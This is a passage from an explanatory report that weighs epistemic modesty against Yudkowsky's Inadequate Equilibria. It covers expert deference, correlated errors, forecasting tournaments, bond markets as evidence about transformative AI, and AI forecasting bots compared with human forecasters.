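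Lewis tries to limit this by arguing that you shouldn't downgrade a peer for disagreeing with you on the question at issue. Otherwise everyone could protect their views by declaring their opponents incompetent. Another commenter objects that if an apparent peer denied something obvious, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, this would surely be a reason to trust her less. Lewis replies that in such cases nearly everyone else agrees with you, so you aren't relying on your opinion alone.

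I think his restriction is slightly too strict. If a doctor's case for a drug depends on an arithmetic error, you may trust her less about that drug, since anyone can check the sum. If you merely find her argument unconvincing, Lewis's warning still applies.

Another question is whether modesty should apply to itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a rule as strong as Lewis's, so by his own standard he should apparently give it up. He exempts the rule from itself, which he admits is inelegant.

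### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky accepts Aumann's theorem and sometimes acts on it. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that they can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers to use at local meetings, while Salamon wanted to improvise a session with some volunteers and see what happened. Yudkowsky thought an improvised session would fail and teach them nothing. They worked on the script for two months, and it failed badly when an experienced organiser tried it.

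Salamon had heard all of Yudkowsky's reasons and still disagreed, and he had judged that in such a situation he was more likely to be right. So he had misjudged which of them was thinking more clearly. He uses "meta-rationality" for the skill of judging whose reasoning, including your own, to trust on a question. He concluded that he was no better at this than Salamon, and has since avoided disagreeing with her once they understand each other's positions. He treats disagreements with the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly.

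Yudkowsky says ordinary deference wouldn't have helped him here, because an outsider at the time would have thought Yudkowsky had the better record of teaching such things. But Lewis would probably have sent both of them to an experienced teacher, who might have told them to test a lesson early. The example does show that Yudkowsky treats some people as peers, and his real disagreement with Lewis is over how many such people there are.

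### What the reviewers objected to

Robin Hanson, in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), treats *Inadequate Equilibria* as two separate books. He admires the larger one, which explains why you can often choose better for yourself than official advice would. Highway officials, for example, may want to please local residents as well as help drivers, so they put up signs that keep through traffic away from those residents. A driver who only wants to reach her destination can then use a map to find a better route than the signs suggest.

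This doesn't explain how a reader can pick the right side when experts disagree, which is what Yudkowsky hopes readers will most often use the book to do. Hanson argues that this requires the reader to be more meta-rational than the disputing experts, not just the general public. Yudkowsky names some signs of meta-rationality, such as knowing probability theory and the research on bias. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people who show these signs pick the right experts more often, or by a large enough margin to justify his confidence.

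Hanson suggests one way to connect the two books. High-status experts may deny that bad incentives affect their advice, and other people may be reluctant to contradict them. Someone willing to say that incentives do affect the advice would then be right more often than people who aren't. But this helps only when you side with low-status experts against high-status ones, and Yudkowsky often does the opposite.

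The Bank of Japan case doesn't settle the matter. In comments on Yudkowsky's first chapter, Lewis argues that the outside view also favoured the Bank's critics. Taking the outside view means estimating your chance of being right from the record of people in a similar position, rather than from the details of your case. Given the critics' record, Lewis thinks he would have sided with them even if he couldn't follow their argument. A better test would be a case where Yudkowsky rejected a policy on his own reasoning alone and turned out to be right.

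Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty seriously if its advocates went on to outperform other people and accomplish great things. In *Book Review* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that modesty should be judged by the mistakes it prevents. His father used to attend sales presentations for time-shares, which give buyers the use of a holiday home for part of each year, and came out of every one convinced that he should buy. His family reminded him that buyers always regretted it, and eventually he accepted that he was probably no exception. This saved him money, though it didn't help him accomplish anything great.

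Alexander grants that the outside view can also go badly wrong. About half of Americans believe in creation, but a biologist shouldn't conclude that evolution has a 50% chance of being true. But three patients in a psychiatric hospital in Ypsilanti, who each believed that he was Christ and the other two were deluded, would have benefited from relying more on the outside view. Alexander complains that the book gives only vague advice on telling such cases apart.

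Yudkowsky writes for readers he considers unusually rational and often too timid. Such readers may exist, but most people seem to trust their own judgment too much. A research review quoted in the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty* found 45 studies in which people gave too little weight to information from others and only four in which they gave it too much.

The stakes also matter, since a time-share buyer commits a lot of money and Yudkowsky risked only the price of some light bulbs. Lewis is happy for people to pursue ideas they expect to fail, and wouldn't have stopped Yudkowsky. Lewis distinguishes how probable a claim looks to you from how probable you think it is after allowing for other people's views. So you can defer to the experts in what you believe and still run a cheap experiment.

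### When averaging fails

Lewis's square-root rule assumes that people's errors are independent. Yudkowsky's account of institutions suggests that they often aren't, because people in the same profession share training and incentives. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows how much this matters.

Suppose n experts estimate some quantity. Each expert's error averages zero and has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. To get the variance of the average, add n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², then divide by n²:

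[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The typical error of the average is the square root of this:

s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r = 0, this is Lewis's s/√n, and the average of a hundred experts' estimates has a typical error of 0.1s. If r = 0.25, the error is about 0.51s, roughly the same as for four independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below 0.5s.

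A profession can therefore be large, capable and badly wrong. But knowing this doesn't by itself let an outsider improve on the experts' estimates. If, as far as she can tell, their shared error is as likely to make their average too high as too low by the same amount, that average is still her best guess. The experts are then efficient relative to her, however inaccurate they are. To do better, she needs evidence about the direction of their error.

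An outsider can sometimes infer from experts' incentives which way they are likely to err. Alexander makes up a set of payoffs for a central banker choosing how much money to create. If the economy booms, the banker gets 10 points under either policy. If it collapses, he gets 0 for having created little money, which is the respectable choice, and −10 for having created a lot. If creating little gives a 40% chance of a boom, that policy is worth 4 points to him on average. Creating a lot is worth 20p − 10, where p is its chance of producing a boom, so he will prefer it only if p is above 70%. A banker with these payoffs will predictably create too little money. An outsider with good evidence that real bankers face such payoffs would know to correct toward creating more.

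She might also have an estimate of her own that doesn't share the experts' error. If it is as accurate as a single expert's, and the experts are a hundred people with independent errors, the best weighted average gives it about 1% of the weight, which matches Lewis's one vote among 101. If the experts' errors instead have a correlation of 0.25 and hers is unrelated to them, her estimate gets about 20%, and including it reduces the average's typical error from 0.51s to 0.45s. This possible gain from an independent estimate is the best argument for listening to outsiders. However, few outsiders are as accurate as an expert, and many have learned the subject from the experts' books. If her typical error is three times an expert's, her share falls to about 3%.

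Lewis can accept all of this, since he already corrects for shared errors and known biases. In the comments on his essay, he reduces the dispute to two claims he attributes to Yudkowsky's side: that experts on many subjects aim at the truth so poorly that a reasonable outsider could do better, and that outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are. The derivation supports the first claim where experts' errors are strongly correlated, but supporting the second requires a record of successes, and Lewis thinks the record is poor. Shulman credits Yudkowsky with some striking successes but thinks he too readily assumes that institutions are dysfunctional.

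### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide such records because the organisers score everyone on the same questions. The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project estimated the probabilities of world events. Tetlock called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of them kept this status the following year, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

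So some people do judge better than others, and their scores can show it. But even very good forecasters rarely beat a good method of combining many people's forecasts. In the project's second year, only one of some 2,800 volunteers, a retired programmer named Doug Lorch, beat its best method.

That method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. The push can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees separate evidence that takes them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, so a plain average of 70% is too cautious.

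These results favour Lewis on the whole. They support giving good forecasters extra weight, which he also recommends, but they give almost nobody a reason to prefer their own forecast to the aggregate. Yudkowsky could answer that the tournament questions resolved quickly and clearly, while a patient or a critic of a central bank may wait years for an answer or never get one. But people in that position also have less chance to find out whether their own judgement is any good.

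Tetlock advises combining the outside view with the details of the case. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* contrasts this with Yudkowsky's tendency to treat the two as competing approaches. Yudkowsky warns that a new situation may have no similar cases to consult, but Tetlock found that superforecasters look for useful comparisons even when an event seems unique.

If everyone deferred, however, the aggregate judgment would get worse. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess mixed the crowd's average so far with her own observation. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, because each guess added less new information. But individual guesses were most accurate at about 78% deference, except perhaps over very long runs.

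Lewis therefore recommends telling others how the evidence looks to you, but deferring to experts in what you finally believe. He quotes Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted on Japan, as someone who does this. Sumner argues for his own theories because he thinks this helps the profession find the truth. But he sees no objective reason to favour his view over fellow economist Paul Krugman's, and says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists support.

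## The idea applied to AI: experts, markets and machines

Yudkowsky works on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems whose goals stay safe as the systems become more capable. In the book's first chapter, he recalls that before 2015 many people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on alignment. He asks whether he should have concluded that there was nothing useful to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it.

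### What neglect can tell you

The modest answer is that he probably should have. AI researchers understood the technology, and if they saw nothing in alignment worth their time, someone who disagreed was probably deluding himself.

Yudkowsky asks what the researchers stood to gain in citations and prestige. A paper on a subject that hardly anyone works on will get few citations, so academics could have neglected alignment no matter how useful the work was.

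An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose you think it 50% likely that useful work exists, and you are sure that academics will neglect the subject if it doesn't. Their neglect should lower your estimate to about 9% if they would take up useful work nine times in ten, but only to about 47% if they would take it up one time in ten.

But neglect never raises the estimate above 50%. Bad incentives can explain why a good idea goes unused, but they don't show that any particular idea is good. Yudkowsky needed separate reasons to think alignment research could succeed.

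Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reasons in a similar way about progress in AI. In November 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, an earlier program from the AI company DeepMind would have needed four times as much play. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that large jumps still happen in areas where a leading company has been working hard. Christiano answered that few people had tried to make programs learn these games quickly, since doing so had almost no economic value.

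Christiano expects researchers and investors to crowd into an area as the money at stake grows, and to find the easy improvements one after another. So he would be very surprised if a neglected area of AI research produced transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Yudkowsky thinks it could, because people often fail to invest in important research. In the book's terms, they disagree about how soon competition will use up the free energy in AI research.

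### Could anyone have predicted the experts' errors?

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. On the four questions about AI, both groups had given low probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved.

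| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four errors ran in the same direction, but they may not be independent. Anyone who didn't expect language models to improve so fast would have been wrong on every question. And seeing afterwards that the forecasts were all too low doesn't show that anyone could have known it in 2022.

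Neither of two simple rules would have reliably given that knowledge. The first is that forecasters underestimate new technology, but in the same tournament they overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The second rule is to trust specialists over generalists, which would have improved forecasts about AI but made those about hydrogen worse. Over all the questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

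Later forecasts are a better test, because forecasters could have learned from the earlier misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with the best scores AI systems reached that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, people forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the hacking test Cybench, they forecast 62% and the result was 82%.

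Adding 15 points to each of these forecasts would have greatly improved the last two and made the first much worse. So forecasters may still have been somewhat too cautious about AI in 2025, but an outsider couldn't have fixed this with a simple correction, because she would have needed to know which tests they were underestimating.

### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky has also underestimated AI. The friend he calls John, who questioned his views on Japan, bet him that AI would improve faster on certain measures than he expected, and won money from him.

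In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky describes a mistake he made when he argued with Robin Hanson in 2008 about how quickly AI might advance. He focused on the possibility that an AI system would improve itself, and overlooked the simpler possibility that researchers would make rapid progress by using far more computing power. He partly blames the attention he paid to an audience that took Hanson's arguments seriously. He still thinks his argument about self-improvement holds for systems that are already very capable.

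Yudkowsky's best-known success is a forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%. AI reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one "bit" of evidence. If you had trusted the two men equally beforehand and had no other evidence, your odds would now be two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

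Even this may be too generous. One commenter on the forecast pointed out that neither man had spent much time on the question, so the result is weak evidence of their deeper views of AI. Another thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than that of either group in the 2022 tournament, but he too thought AI would probably fail.

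Ten independent wins at these odds would favour him by a factor of about a thousand. Christiano wanted more bets for this reason. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear disagreement they could settle in time. Even after a long run of successes, we might not know whom to trust about AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

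### What interest rates say about AI

Bond traders have more money at stake than tournament forecasters. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the bond market did not expect transformative AI soon. They used a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption even over time. The term ρ measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive then. People have little reason to save if they expect to become much richer soon or to die soon. Either belief reduces the supply of savings and so raises r.

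With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% a year gives 31%. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. In a fuller model that allows for uncertainty, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to that rate.

If the market was wrong, traders were missing an enormous profit. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by roughly 1% for each year of its duration, a measure of how long its payments take to arrive. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds, with an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Counting only bonds with more than ten years to run, Chow and colleagues estimated that traders could make at least $1 trillion by betting on the rise. They thought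 it more likely that AI was further off than that traders had missed such a profit.

A commenter objected that a price can only reflect what traders think about, and that hardly any of them were thinking about transformative AI. Other commenters argued about whether the market had been slow to react to Covid-19. Share prices began to crash around 20 February 2020, weeks after some commenters had started stocking up on supplies. But 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so traders may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading.

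There is now some evidence that bond traders do react to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines American bond yields, the annual returns from holding bonds to maturity, around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, and falls this large are unlikely to be chance. They came mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

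This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In a simple model, the average fall means that investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points or their annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to have either effect.

Other explanations don't require investors to have become more pessimistic about growth. For example, AI may enrich people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds.

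Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue instead that good news about AI raises expected tax revenue, which makes government debt safer and so lowers its yield. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

The link between growth and interest rates may also be looser than the equation suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings expensive new medical treatments, for example, people may save more now to afford them. As in Fama's joint hypothesis problem, low interest rates count against transformative AI only if the theory connecting the two is right.

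### Right about a catastrophe, and no richer

Yudkowsky replied that Chow and colleagues were right that someone who knows the world will end in 2030 shouldn't save for retirement, but wrong that she can expect to make money by betting on it. If an AI system kills everyone before interest rates rise, the bet never pays. An ordinary bond trader has little reason to make it, because she will be dead if she is right and may lose her job if she is wrong.

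Whether the bet is worth making depends on how much warning the market gets. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI before her bet ends. If rates rise by three points while money is still useful, a bet against bonds with a duration of 20 years gains about 60%. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, assume that the bet loses 20%. If catastrophe comes without warning, her money is worthless whether or not she made the bet, so that case doesn't affect her choice. Let w be the share of AI scenarios in which rates rise in time. Her expected gain is

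0.5 × w × 60% − 0.5 × 20% = 30%w − 10%.

She gains on average only if w is more than a third. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over several years should probably make the bet, and someone who expects a sudden catastrophe should not.

So the bond price could be both inefficient and inexploitable relative to a person with good evidence that a sudden catastrophe is coming. As in Boomville, she can predict that the price is wrong but can't get rich from it. People can short-sell the bonds, which they couldn't do with the houses, but the profit comes too late to spend.

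This also limits what everyone else can infer from low interest rates. If traders had expected a gradual AI boom, they would have pushed rates up, so low rates are some evidence against one. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden catastrophe, since few traders would bet on it even if they thought it likely. But a price isn't necessarily wrong just because nobody would correct it, and a person without special evidence about AI still has no reason to think she knows better.

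Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing avoids the problem of timing. If you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, and you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average. You can spend the money now, even if prices never come to reflect your view. So if the resource you want is spending before the catastrophe, you can exploit the market, though only as far as lenders allow. Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic. He wanted clearer signs that AI was close, long-term loans on offer, and something useful to do with the money.

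### Machines that choose as well as estimate

On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses efficiency to reason about what a very capable AI system would do. Relative efficiency in estimates, the kind described so far, he calls epistemic. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better way for it to get what it wants. Write U for how well an outcome satisfies the system's own goals, a for the strategy it chooses and K for what you know. Then for every strategy s that you can think of,

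E[U | a, K] ≥ E[U | s, K].

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to make paperclips. Someone predicts that it will follow a plan that makes a million of them, but you can see a plan that would make two million. You shouldn't be confident that the system will follow your plan, because it may have found a better one, but you should doubt that it will follow the first plan. If it does, your plan probably had a flaw or the first plan was better than it looked.

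Most people should already think about chess programs this way. If a program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an amateur, she should conclude that she has misunderstood the position. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he thought a grandmaster with hours to study the board might still find a better move than a program that would easily beat her. A program can therefore be much stronger than any human player without being efficient relative to all of them.

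Yudkowsky uses the same standard to argue that corporations aren't superintelligences. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long known was a mistake. The investors couldn't profit by correcting the mistake themselves, so it lasted. If companies were instrumentally efficient, you could get the best nuclear power plant humans can imagine just by contracting a company to build it.

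A commenter on the entry objects that arguments about AI safety rarely need such a strong property. An AI system could cause great harm, or create great wealth, while being worse than people at some things. The commenter adds that assuming a system is better at everything makes the safety problem easier, and that some solutions for AI might also work for organisations.

Yudkowsky concedes that conclusions often don't need an assumption as strong as efficiency. He defends it as something to expect from a system with enough cognitive power, and as a short answer to people who predict that a brilliant machine will do something obviously stupid. That seems fair. But the commenter is right about safety, because a system that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous even if it plays chess badly.

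Another commenter offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that the system is better than people at every task, so it could predict any error that people could predict, and would correct it. However, that assumption includes being better at finding its own mistakes, which is already most of the conclusion.

### AI forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments that directly compare forecasting programs, or bots, with people. A team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters, and a score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer tournament, a difference far too small to establish that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still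 beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, another comparison, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects to this comparison with an old human score.

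Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He has changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that by 20 August 2026 a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open competition between people and machines.

But equal average scores don't make the bots efficient relative to the professionals. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with numerical answers and worse on multiple-choice questions. These samples were small, but if the pattern held, a professional would know where to correct the bots.

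Market prices are a harder test. For some of its questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None did reliably better than the price, after allowing for some looking good by luck.

Yet some bots seem to make money on such markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports a founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A bot can search hundreds of small markets every week for errors that would take a person hours to find. Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply his money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because his bot had already taken the easy profits and similar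 bots were now competing for the rest, using up the market's free energy.

Relative to most people, a good bot is probably already efficient on the short-term questions in these tournaments. It is harder to know how much to trust its answers to other questions. Alexander asked two bots how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful, arguing that the question was unlike those the bots are good at, and that AI specialists have predicted AI better than superforecasters in the past. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots' answers the first time they seriously challenged his views.
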